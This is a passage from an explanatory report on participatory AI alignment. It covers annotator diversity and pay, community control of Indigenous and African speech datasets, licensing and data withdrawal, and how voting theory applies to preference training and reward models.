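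The models agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, by 18 to 27 points on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. This means a model agreed with an expert on roughly 9 to 14 fewer comparisons in every hundred than another expert did. Models that were worse at this exercise also produced worse groupings of the statements, so an organizer who uses a model to sort thousands of comments could end up with opposing views in the same group. But five of the six experts worked at one think tank, and all six were between 25 and 35, so the exercise measures agreement with a small professional circle. An organizer could repeat it with some of the people who wrote the comments.

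### More raters need more varied answers

Developers can try to correct a model's one-sidedness by collecting preference data from a wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described their values and wrote a few sentences about how a chatbot should behave. They then talked to chatbots on subjects they chose, rated up to four answers to their opening message and continued with the model they had rated highest. Because each rating is linked to a profile, researchers can see which participants preferred which answers. The models' ranking changed with the raters' region, so a company that recruits in one region may pick a different model from one that recruits worldwide.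 *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the same profiles for experiments on adapting models to individual users.

PRISM's diverse raters had to choose from answers that lacked diversity. Zhang and colleagues give the example of people who tell a chatbot about a loss. One person would like an answer that draws on their faith, and another would prefer secular comfort. If all four answers are secular, the religious person still has to pick one, and the developer records a preference for secular comfort. In the researchers' tests, an ordinary set of four answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time and one that emphasized security 30% of the time.

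To fix this, they asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", which raised the figures to 60% and 53%. They then used PRISM's opening messages to train models to favor each set of values in turn. When trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the retrained models did little better than chance against their earlier versions. When trained on the more varied answers from one model, they won about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

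GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers in this experiment and judged the outcome, so the win rates don't show that people would like the retrained models. But the results do show that raters can change a model only if at least one of the answers they choose from is close to what they want. Recruiting people with traditional values achieves little if all four answers are versions of the model's default.

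The researchers used the new method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of choices made by people in the same five countries. The table compares it with PRISM and an older dataset from Anthropic.

| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (2022) | PRISM (2024) | Community Alignment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
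| Average per annotator | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per request | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |

In Anthropic's data, each person supplied nearly 1% of the comparisons on average, so a few annotators' tastes could influence a model used by millions. The last row matters for studying disagreement because when only one person judges each request, a developer can't tell whether two annotators disagreed or saw different requests. Community Alignment also includes written explanations for 44% of the choices. However, its five countries are a small part of the world, and standard training on such data would average out many of the differences between annotators.

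### Annotators' pay and their right to disagree

Annotators are stakeholders in their own right. They depend on the work for income, and some of them spend their days reading abuse.

Reported pay varies widely. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. For DICES, Homan and colleagues say only that the contractors' wages complied with living wage laws, and cite privacy concerns for not giving an hourly rate. In 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that Kenyan workers who labeled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Research teams that publish their rates probably pay better than most, so their figures are a poor guide to pay in commercial work. A company that commissions labels should publish what the annotators receive, because the fee it pays a contractor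 can be much higher.

Quality checks can penalize annotators for disagreeing with the majority. Suppose a fifth of the remarks in a batch target the three annotators from the earlier example, who object to every one of these remarks while the other seven object to none. If all ten agree on everything else, the three will match the majority 80% of the time and the other seven 100%. A contractor that dismisses anyone below 90% would lose those three, whose judgment the developer needs. Annotators who know about such a rule have a reason to guess what others will say instead of giving their own view.

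The DICES team flagged raters who disagreed unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or worked suspiciously fast or slowly. A person then inspected each flagged rater's answers before the team removed anyone. In the part of the dataset with 350 conversations, this process removed six of 29 Black raters and five of 30 White raters, so it did not obviously single out either group. The manual check is worth the effort, and developers should publish removal figures by group.

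Annotators also need to be able to decline to label an item. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) describes a dataset of YouTube comments about celebrities in public controversies. Its organizers recruited 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers with an interest in the subject instead of hiring online workers, and let them leave a comment unlabeled. If many annotators skip the same comment, the available labels may not fit it. People who volunteer out of interest don't represent the general public, but paid workers could have the same option, as long as skipping a comment doesn't reduce their pay.

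Even when annotators can decline to answer or add an explanation, no one has to respond. To contest a label or an instruction, they need to be able to appeal to someone who doesn't decide whether they keep their job, and to be paid for the time it takes. If an appeal succeeds, the developer should correct the instructions for everyone and recheck the labels that relied on the old ones.

Keeping individual labels creates a risk for annotators too, because a dataset that links thousands of judgments to someone's ethnicity, politics and sexual orientation may let others identify that person. Gordon and colleagues propose warning annotators about this before they take part. The DICES researchers merged their four Middle Eastern and North African raters into a category called "Other" to protect their anonymity, but this also made it impossible to see how those four judged the conversations.

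## Building datasets under the control of the communities they come from

Publishing a dataset can expose the people who contributed to it and affect people who did not. If 300 speakers of a small language record their voices, a company that obtains the recordings can use them to sell products in a language that thousands of others also speak. Community data governance means giving a community authority over how data about it or from it is collected, used and licensed. Mushkani counts control over licensing as a form of participation in AI, alongside co-design and oversight.

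### From the first meeting to the right to withdraw

A community first has to decide whether to collect data at all. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes (iwi) in New Zealand's far north, held its first discussions with elders in 2013. According to *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025), the elders resolved to nurture the region's Māori language and to use new technology to help it survive. Many projects instead begin with a research team that already has a grant and a list of languages, so the speakers can only decide whether to take part.

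Some material should stay out of a dataset even if individuals are willing to share it. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that Māori widely regard whakapapa as sacred. Whakapapa covers ancestry, DNA and people's ties to their land. A speech project can mostly avoid such material by asking people to describe pictures instead of telling family stories.

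A speaker can consent to the use of their own recording, but not on behalf of everyone else who shares their language or ancestors. Free, prior and informed consent is the standard way of asking a group for its consent. It comes from the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples of 2007, which applies it to matters such as relocation and projects on Indigenous land. Consent is free if nobody pressures the community, prior if the organizer asks before work starts and leaves time for the community's own procedures, and informed if the community knows who will use the data, for what purpose, and what the risks are. The community answers through its own representative institutions and can refuse. Wintec's *Data sovereignty* reproduces principles from the Māori network Te Mana Raraunga that extend this standard to all data from or about Māori.

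The declaration is not legally binding, and the organizer still has to find out which institution can approve or refuse the project. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* points out that the United States alone has 575 federally recognized tribes, and that each may take its own approach to AI. A language that several tribes share may have no single institution that can make decisions about it. The organizer also needs each person's consent, since a council that approves a project can't oblige anyone to be recorded.

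Whoever builds the dataset should document these decisions. One common format is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). It consists of answers to set questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and processed it, what uses suit it, and who distributes and maintains it. The questions include whether individuals consented and whether they can revoke their consent. The data statement, from Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), focuses on language data and describes the dialect, the speakers, the annotators and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. Neither format originally included group consent, so a community project should record it and name the body that agreed.

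Where data is stored determines who can copy it in practice. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a presentation on Te Hiku's work, Mahelona (2022) advised communities not to keep their data on "free" platforms such as YouTube. The Māori company Āhau encrypts family records on users' own devices or on a computer belonging to the kinship group, so the company holds no copy. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) reports on Te Pā Tūwatawata, a new storage network for Māori organizations that is independent of the government's sites. Running independent systems costs money every year. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that when the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan needed somewhere to run a synthetic Māori voice, a Wellington company donated hosting and computing power, but only for a year.

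The license then sets out who may use the data and on what conditions. A separate agreement can divide the benefits, such as jobs, fees, credit as authors or free use of the finished tool. People should settle whether data can be withdrawn before they choose a license, because some licenses make withdrawal impossible, but they usually think about it last.

### Māori speech under guardianship

By 2017 Te Hiku had digitized thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews, and transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. To train software to do it, the broadcaster asked the public to read phrases aloud. In 10 days about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings totaling 310 hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). Te Hiku promised to look after the recordings as kaitiaki, or guardians, while the speakers kept ownership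 of their audio. A data scientist on the project thought only a Māori organization could have managed it. The resulting system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English.

Te Hiku put the idea of guardianship (kaitiakitanga) into its licenses. Outsiders must sign a binding agreement before they can use the programming interface to its speech tools. The agreement forbids using the tools for surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori language, mining Māori data, or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Papa Reo, Te Hiku's project for developing these tools, extends its guardianship to models derived from the data. If the license protected only the recordings, a company could train a model on them and do what it liked with the model.

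Technology companies tried to buy rights to the data, but Te Hiku refused. In *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, Gazibara quotes Peter Lucas-Jones, now the broadcaster's chief executive, who recalled that speakers' grandparents had been beaten for using Māori and said "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service." The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* gives another reason. It recognizes the value of public data but notes that most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from it. A company with more computers and engineers could turn the same recordings into a product sooner and keep the income.

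Guardianship works only if people can trust the guardian. A speaker from another part of the country has to trust Te Hiku, which answers to five northern tribes. Its broad ban on uses that conflict with Māori data sovereignty lets it stop abuses nobody foresaw, but also makes it hard for applicants to predict whether it will approve a use. Publishing its decisions with reasons would help with both problems.

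The approach is spreading. Papa Reo aims to help other small language communities build their own tools. It has seven years of government funding, starting in 2020, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster. Keegan's voice model imitates a real speaker, Ngaringi Katipa, so closely that the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* describes the two as hard to tell apart. Keegan is discussing guardianship of the model with Katipa's three tribes instead of releasing it, because he thinks they should be its guardians, not the university.

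### Volunteer recordings that anyone may use

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, started Common Voice in 2017 on the opposite principle. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, and other volunteers vote on whether each recording matches its text. Mozilla gives up copyright in the results under a legal tool called CC0, so anyone may use the recordings without paying, asking permission or naming the source. By mid-2025 the collection held more than 30,000 hours in more than 180 languages, according to *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025), a transcript from the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum.

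Volunteers benefit if someone builds a good tool in their language, but people who download the data don't have to build one. The forum's organizers described "an awakening and sentiment change among the language communities", with concerns about fair investment and local control. Since October 2025, Mozilla has distributed Common Voice only through its Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where other organizations can publish datasets on their own terms. This gives communities an alternative for new recordings but does not affect copies of the old ones.

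Mozilla's openness also helped Te Hiku, which built its first speech recognizer by adapting an open-source model from Mozilla. Te Hiku had 310 hours of recorded speech, far less than developers typically used for English, so starting with a model that had already learned about speech in general was a great advantage.

### Translation data by African speakers and researchers

Masakhane, a network of African researchers and language speakers that began in 2019, let people from the communities take part in the research itself. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), which lists the symbol ∀ ("for all") as its first author, describes how people joined as translators, text collectors, programmers or evaluators, many without formal training. They built translation datasets and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, for more than 30 languages. Speakers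 also judged the quality of the translations for about a third of those languages.

The Masakhane network had less control over its training data. It trained many of its early models on JW300, a collection of translations from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. The collection's hosts later took it down because the website's terms forbade text mining. For *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), David Adelani and colleagues, many of them in Masakhane, built a new collection of translated news in 16 African languages, eight of which had not appeared in any earlier test set. They found that a few thousand good translations in a language were enough to adapt a large existing model to it. They published the data for noncommercial use only.

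Science's *AI often mangles African languages* (2024) describes another Masakhane project, which planned to translate research papers into six languages spoken by about 140 million people. Members have since worked on larger collections. Vukosi Marivate, one of the network's founders, worked on African Next Voices, which by 2025 had recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages with Gates Foundation funding. His research group at the University of Pretoria, Data Science for Social Impact, is now gathering text for a language model. Its *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) reports that only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training, are in an African language.

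Other funders are paying for such data. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on grants for work in health, farming and justice. In Senegal, a partnership that includes a government ministry and the French embassy has collected more than 210 hours of Wolof, Pulaar and Serer, according to allAfrica's *Plus de 210 heures de données vocales collectées en trois langues nationales* (2026). Anyone judging such a project should consider who can refuse someone use of the data, as well as how many hours and languages it covers.

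### Who owns Google's African speech data

WAXAL, which Google released in February 2026, is a good test of that question. The first release contained over 11,000 hours of speech in 21 African languages (Brittle Paper, *Speech data for 21 African languages is now open access*, 2026). *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with 27 languages and more than 14,100 hours, of which about 2,340 are transcribed. African organizations led the collection from 2021 to 2024, and Google provided technical guidance.

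Diack and colleagues write that the partners "retained full ownership of the collected data". The partners are two universities, a Rwandan technology company and two media firms. The 5,021 people whose speech has been transcribed do not own the data, although the researchers call the arrangement "community-owned". The participants consented individually to the data's release under a permissive license.

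That license, CC BY 4.0, lets anyone copy or adapt the data and sell products based on it, as long as they credit the source. The owner can't revoke it for people who follow its terms. So although the University of Ghana owns its recordings, it can't stop a company from using them, charge the company a fee, or prohibit their use for surveillance. After release, ownership mainly gives the university credit and the freedom to also offer the same data under other terms.

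Still, training on WAXAL makes speech recognizers more accurate. Diack and colleagues retrained three of them on it and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. For Google's own Gemma model, the average over 19 languages fell from 98% to 43%. For OpenAI's Whisper, it fell from 123% to 51% (the rate can exceed 100% because a model may add words nobody said). These models still make too many mistakes for a hospital or court to rely on, but they were almost useless before. Google, its competitors and African start-ups all benefit from the improvement.

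WAXAL also includes studio recordings of 103 people for making synthetic voices. The researchers write that they balanced these people's rights against the benefit to the community, and believe the technology's benefits outweigh unforeseen risks. That may be true overall, but strangers can now use these recordings to build synthetic voices, and the speakers would bear any harm from misuse.

The four projects divide control and benefits as follows:

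| Project | Who decides on reuse | What companies may do | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media | The broadcaster, on behalf of five tribes | Use the tools after signing an agreement | Māori speakers first, then approved users |
| Common Voice | Nobody, after release | Anything the law allows | Anyone able to build with the data, and speakers if someone does |
| Masakhane's translated news | The researchers who made it | Noncommercial work only, unless they get permission | African researchers, and speakers if better translation reaches them |
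| WAXAL | Nobody, in practice, after release | Anything lawful, with credit | Developers including Google, the partner organizations, and speakers if tools reach them |

### Recording people with impaired speech

One offshoot of WAXAL is a dataset made with disabled people in Ghana. Speech recognizers often fail people with cerebral palsy or a stammer because they were trained on other kinds of speech. In *WAXAL*, Google's overview of the project, Siyavora and Diack (2026) report that partners recorded such speakers in Akan, a widely spoken Ghanaian language. The partners produced the first open-source dataset of impaired speech in Akan and a guide for others who want to collect similar recordings. Meeting people in person and asking them to describe pictures worked better than giving them text to read. A website like Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences alone, would probably have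 missed many of these speakers.

Releasing speech recordings openly carries a greater risk for people whose speech is affected by a medical condition. A neighbor may recognize the speaker even if the dataset includes no name, and learn about the condition from the recording. Organizers should explain this risk before anyone agrees to open release, and offer restricted access as an alternative.

People who contribute to sign-language datasets can't easily hide their identity, because facial expressions are part of the grammar. In *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language*, Dalton-Reedy (2026) reports that the New Zealand Sign Language Board wants more Deaf people, including Deaf Māori, to help develop sign-language AI. The board's chair fears that wrong signs could do serious harm in health care and in court.

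### Indigenous authority and open data

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are the best-known statement of the case for community control. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have the authority to govern it. Those who work with the data have to show how they support Indigenous self-determination, and they should put people's rights and well-being first at every stage.

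The alliance wrote them to complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two sets are compatible in principle, since "accessible" data may require a login and come with conditions. But the alliance's principles conflict with open licensing, which by its usual definition lets anyone use data for any purpose. A dataset isn't open in this sense if its guardians exclude surveillance companies.

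Supporters of open data argue that a language without public data gets no tools. They can point to WAXAL's error rates and to Te Hiku's own use of an open model. Restrictions may also hurt small users most, because a student or a local start-up can't afford a lawyer to negotiate access. Other researchers can't check results based on closed data, and the data may disappear if the guardian runs out of money.

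Defenders of CARE reply that equal access does not bring equal benefit when users have such unequal resources. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist interviewed in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), fears that communities will lose the value of their data if they keep handing it to companies that "don't care about us". If a language community has authority over its recordings, it also has the right to keep them closed, even when opening them would produce better software.

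Both sides have a point, and whether data should be open depends partly on what it contains. The case for openness is good for picture descriptions in a language with 20 million speakers, provided the contributors know what they are agreeing to. It is much weaker for genealogies or sacred songs, because better software can't make up for a community's loss of control over them.

Some African lawyers and researchers have tried to combine wide access with fairer terms. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) proposes the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which gives users in Africa and other developing countries easier terms than users in rich countries, who must share benefits in return. The Esethu license, which researchers presented in 2025 with a dataset of isiXhosa speech, also favors African users. These licenses address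 the objection about students and start-ups, but a foreign company might get around them through a local subsidiary. Taiuru, a Māori data specialist, proposes five more licenses based on Te Hiku's and on Māori ideas of property. Each new license makes datasets harder to combine, because a developer who trains a model on data under ten different licenses has to meet ten sets of conditions.

### When nobody asked the community

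A license protects a community only if developers ask for the data. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. That is more than four times what Te Hiku collected from its volunteers, but only 0.2% of Whisper's training data. The Papa Reo team responded by asking where such data came from, who gave access to it, and who gave developers the right to build on it and publish the result (Willison, 2023). The same dispute has reached music, where AI companies used well-known songs from New Zealand and Australia without permission, according to Husband (2026), in *Dame Hinewehi Mohi*.

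Opt-outs are the usual remedy. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. European copyright law lets rights holders reserve their works from commercial text and data mining, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Many owners have opted out. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied 14,000 web domains behind common training datasets and found that within a year, restrictions had come to cover about 5% of the text in one large collection and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

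An opt-out reverses the logic of free, prior and informed consent by treating silence as agreement. In many cases, it also gives the decision to the wrong party. The owner of a video platform can block crawlers or sell them access, but the elder who speaks in a video can't, and neither can her tribe. An opt-out works only if crawler operators choose or are obliged to respect it, and it comes too late for pages they have already copied. Wider use of opt-outs would also shrink the already tiny supply of text in small languages, so a community that wants tools needs to be able to permit use on its own terms as well as refuse it.

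Documentation can reveal that consent is missing, though it doesn't fix the problem. The Papa Reo team could object to the 1,381 hours because OpenAI's researchers had listed Whisper's training data by language. A full datasheet would also have required the researchers to describe how they collected the recordings and whether the speakers had agreed. The answer might have been embarrassing enough to change their plans. But a developer can truthfully write "no consent" and still publish the model unless a law, a funder or a customer requires consent.

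Even communities with their own rules often lack legal backing. Kukutai describes digital labels that communities attach to cultural material in libraries and databases to state their conditions for its use. Three Māori tribes have applied such labels to a national biodiversity database. The labels help researchers who want to behave well, but no court will enforce them, and New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognize collective privacy.

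### What withdrawal can undo

Deleting a recording is easy while only one organization holds it. After that, the effect of a withdrawal depends on where the data has gone:

| Where the data is | What a withdrawal can achieve |
|---|---|
| With the community or its guardian | Deletion of the recording |
| With users who signed an agreement | Deletion of their copies too, if the agreement requires it |
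| In an open dataset | Removal from future versions, but not from copies already downloaded |
| In a model that its developer keeps private | Retraining without the data, or closing the model |
| In a model that anyone can download | A corrected new version, while old copies stay in use |

Training on a recording usually makes small changes to millions or billions of numbers in the model. Many other recordings change the same numbers, so the only certain way to remove one contribution is to train the model again without it. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed reducing this retraining by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. If there were 20 equal parts and all of one speaker's recordings were in the same part, removing them would mean retraining on a twentieth of the data. But each of these models learns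 from less data and may be weaker, and developers of large language models normally train a single network on all the data.

Faster methods, which adjust a finished model so that it no longer appears to know something, are unreliable. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of them on language models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Methods meant to keep the rest of the model useful left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place. When the researchers then compressed the models, a routine step for saving memory, the figure rose to 83%. A developer that offers withdrawal should therefore say whether it will delete the data from the dataset, retrain the model or only adjust it.

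Whether deleting a speaker's recordings from a dataset is enough depends on the model trained on them. Each of 5,021 speakers has only a slight influence on a speech recognizer, so deletion may satisfy a speaker who wants to withdraw. A synthetic voice based on one speaker is derived almost entirely from her recordings, so a promise to delete them but keep the voice would do almost nothing for her.

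Regulators can order a company to destroy a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 when it made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete face recognition models built with its users' photos. Such orders work when the company holds the only copies. Whisper is a harder case because OpenAI published the model for anyone to download. *Māori language governance & removal*, a request by mmitchell on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposed working with Māori on how their data may be used, and retraining and re-releasing Whisper without that data. Another user pointed out that this version covered only English and that the multilingual ones were elsewhere. Even a retrained Whisper would not have replaced the copies on other people's computers, and a version OpenAI released in November 2023 still lists Māori among its languages.

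For withdrawal to be effective, a community therefore has to keep control of the model as well as the data. Like Te Hiku, it can let outsiders use the model through an interface, which the guardian can close. If it lets others train their own models, the agreement should require them to record which version of the data they used for each model, forbid them to publish the models, and set a deadline for retraining after a withdrawal.

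## Combining answers that conflict

Communities that control their own data still have to settle disagreements among their members, and so does anyone who asks people to vote on principles or rate a chatbot's answers. An aggregation rule turns many people's answers into one decision, dataset or model behavior. Every consultation uses one, even if nobody has stated it. For example, a manager who summarizes the main themes of 300 comments probably gives the most weight to points that are frequent or well put.

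Suppose 100 people rank three answers that a chatbot could give to a man who asks whether to lend his brother money. Answer A advises him to refuse, answer B suggests a written loan agreement, and answer C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty people rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A.

If the organizer compares the answers two at a time, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. The Borda count, named after an 18th-century French mathematician, instead gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third:

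| Answer | Majority comparisons won | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 120 |
| B | 1 | 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 |
| C | 0 | 60 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 40 |

A wins by majority and B wins on points, the method the food charity in Pittsburgh used to combine its participants' models. Both results are defensible, since most people prefer A to B, but 40 people put A last and nobody puts B last. To choose well between the two results, the organizer would need to know how strongly people feel, which rankings don't record.

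B also wins only because C is on the list, even though nobody prefers C to B. Without C, A would have had 60 points and B 40. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider this a particular problem for language models, because developers usually generate the candidate answers with a model that tends to produce several versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but someone still has to decide how to measure similarity.

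### Preference training as a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that training a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers in effect combines those choices by Borda count, a voting rule. Under certain conditions, the model ranks the answers by how often a randomly chosen rater prefers each one to another answer picked at random. The proof deals with "hidden context", meaning anything that influences the raters' choices but that the reward model isn't given, such as who the raters are.

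In the example, people prefer A in 60% of its comparisons. They prefer B to A 40% of the time and to C every time, which averages 70%. C's average is 20%. These averages are the Borda points on another scale. Fitting the standard reward formula to them gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that about 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Halpern and colleagues explain that when some answers appear in comparisons more often than others, each answer's score depends mostly on how it does against the common ones.

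Many developers also replace the raters' individual choices with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to one that ranks answers by how many comparisons they win by majority. In the example, A would then rank first instead of B, so a step that engineers may regard as cleaning the data can reverse the outcome.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on users' choices between answers teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and seriously harms students who need the money. A majority vote would have produced the same result. Training doesn't account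 for this difference because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. The researchers prove that no method can always work out the average benefit from comparisons alone.

An organizer could ask people how much an answer matters to them, though they may then exaggerate. Raters can already gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. If 21 of the 60 people who favor A pretended to prefer C to B, B would fall to 119 points and A would win.

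Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the unsafe answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into unsafe behavior. Using the low end of each answer's range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

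A trained reward model can even go against a unanimous preference. Luise Ge and colleagues proved this in 2024 for simple models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that it can also happen with more flexible models, including some small neural networks. They treat each written principle as a voter, so an answer can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward. The cause is that one set of parameters has to fit every comparison. Common comparisons and those between very different answers influence the fit most, so a unanimous choice between two similar answers may have little effect. The researchers constructed their examples to prove that the failure is possible, so the examples don't show how often it occurs in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy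 also prove that, for the simple models, the problem disappears under suitable assumptions if the comparisons cover all kinds of difference evenly. This suggests that developers could reduce it by choosing comparisons more carefully.

### What the Polis score protects

The Polis score decided which statements entered the public's constitution in Anthropic's 2023 consultation. For each opinion group, the software estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement as

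(agree + 1) / (votes + 2),

and multiplies the results for all groups. The added 1 and 2 stop a statement from getting a perfect score on a handful of votes. If three people in a group vote and all agree, the estimate is 0.8.

Suppose there are two groups, of 600 and 400 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Agreement in group of 600 | Agreement in group of 400 | Overall agreement | Score |
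|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 40% | 70% | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 |
| Statement 2 | 68% | 66% | 67% | 0.68 × 0.66 = 0.45 |

Statement 1 has more supporters, but most of the smaller group does not support it, so statement 2 ranks higher. Huang and colleagues chose the score to guard against a "tyranny of the majority". With two groups, a statement could reach their cut-off of 0.723 only if at least 72% of each group agreed, so either group could block it. If support was equal in both groups, about 85% of each had to agree.

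People who don't form a group of their own gain nothing from this. Suppose 50 blind participants all object to a statement because it would make the chatbot harder to use with a screen reader. They vote like everyone else on other matters, so the software places them in the group of 600. If the other 550 members agree, along with 95% of the second group, the statement scores 0.87 and easily passes. If the software had treated the 50 as a third group, the score would have been about 0.02. An organizer who knows that a statement affects a particular minority should check that minority's votes separately.

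The score also makes it hard to adopt a rule meant to benefit a minority if a larger group dislikes it. Each additional group multiplies the score by another number below 1, so scores from consultations with different numbers of groups are not comparable. Three groups with 85% agreement each give a score of 0.61, which would have fallen below Anthropic's cut-off.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

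No voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. He set conditions that sound modest:

- The group's ranking must cover all the options and can't run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group must rank A above B.
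- The group's order of A and B must depend only on how individuals order A and B, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow proved that the only rule that meets all the conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. The Borda count breaks the last condition, as the clumsy answer C showed, and majority comparison can break the first.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters ranking three options. A majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), another prefers B to C (13 to 10), and a third prefers C to A (15 to 8). The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which in this case ignores the narrowest of the three majorities, puts B first. An organizer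 who picked the rule after seeing the votes could therefore choose any winner. To prevent this, the organizer should publish the rule before collecting answers. The organizer should also run the data through several other rules afterwards. If they all give the same result, the choice of rule did not matter. If they don't, the organizer should report that the public's answers did not settle the question.

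Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws a stronger conclusion from Arrow's theorem, arguing that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model on human feedback while respecting democratic norms. Every rule does give something up, but some sacrifices are smaller than others. Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual response is to relax Arrow's last condition and let opinions of C affect the order of A and B. The theorem also does not cover votes between only two options, and it assumes that people submit only rankings.

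Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, contrasts adding up individual views with a democratic process, which can show that people have actively endorsed the result. Arrow's theorem still applies, since a democratic body also needs a voting rule. But people who agreed to the rule in advance have a reason to accept its results when they lose.

### AI systems as voting rules

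Arrow's theorem founded modern social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups can combine individual preferences into decisions. Researchers have applied the theory to AI in earnest since about 2024. In a paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory should guide who gives feedback, what form the feedback takes, and how developers combine it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the voting rule inside ordinary training "the hidden ballot in the loss function". The loss function is the formula for errors that training tries to minimize.

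Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose treating an entire AI system as a voting rule that takes a request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in it, and produces an outcome. An auditor can then test the system against standards from voting theory. For example, to check whether taking part can harm people, the auditor removes one stakeholder's preferences and sees whether that person would have preferred the new outcome. To check whether consultation helped at all, the auditor compares the system's answer with the one it gives when it ignores everyone's preferences. The system fails this test if all stakeholders prefer the second answer. Because AI systems are complex and partly random, Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often a system fails such tests instead of requiring it to pass every time.

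They warn that a system can meet some standards trivially. For example, a system that ignores everyone treats all stakeholders equally. Equal treatment may also be the wrong aim when people's stakes differ.

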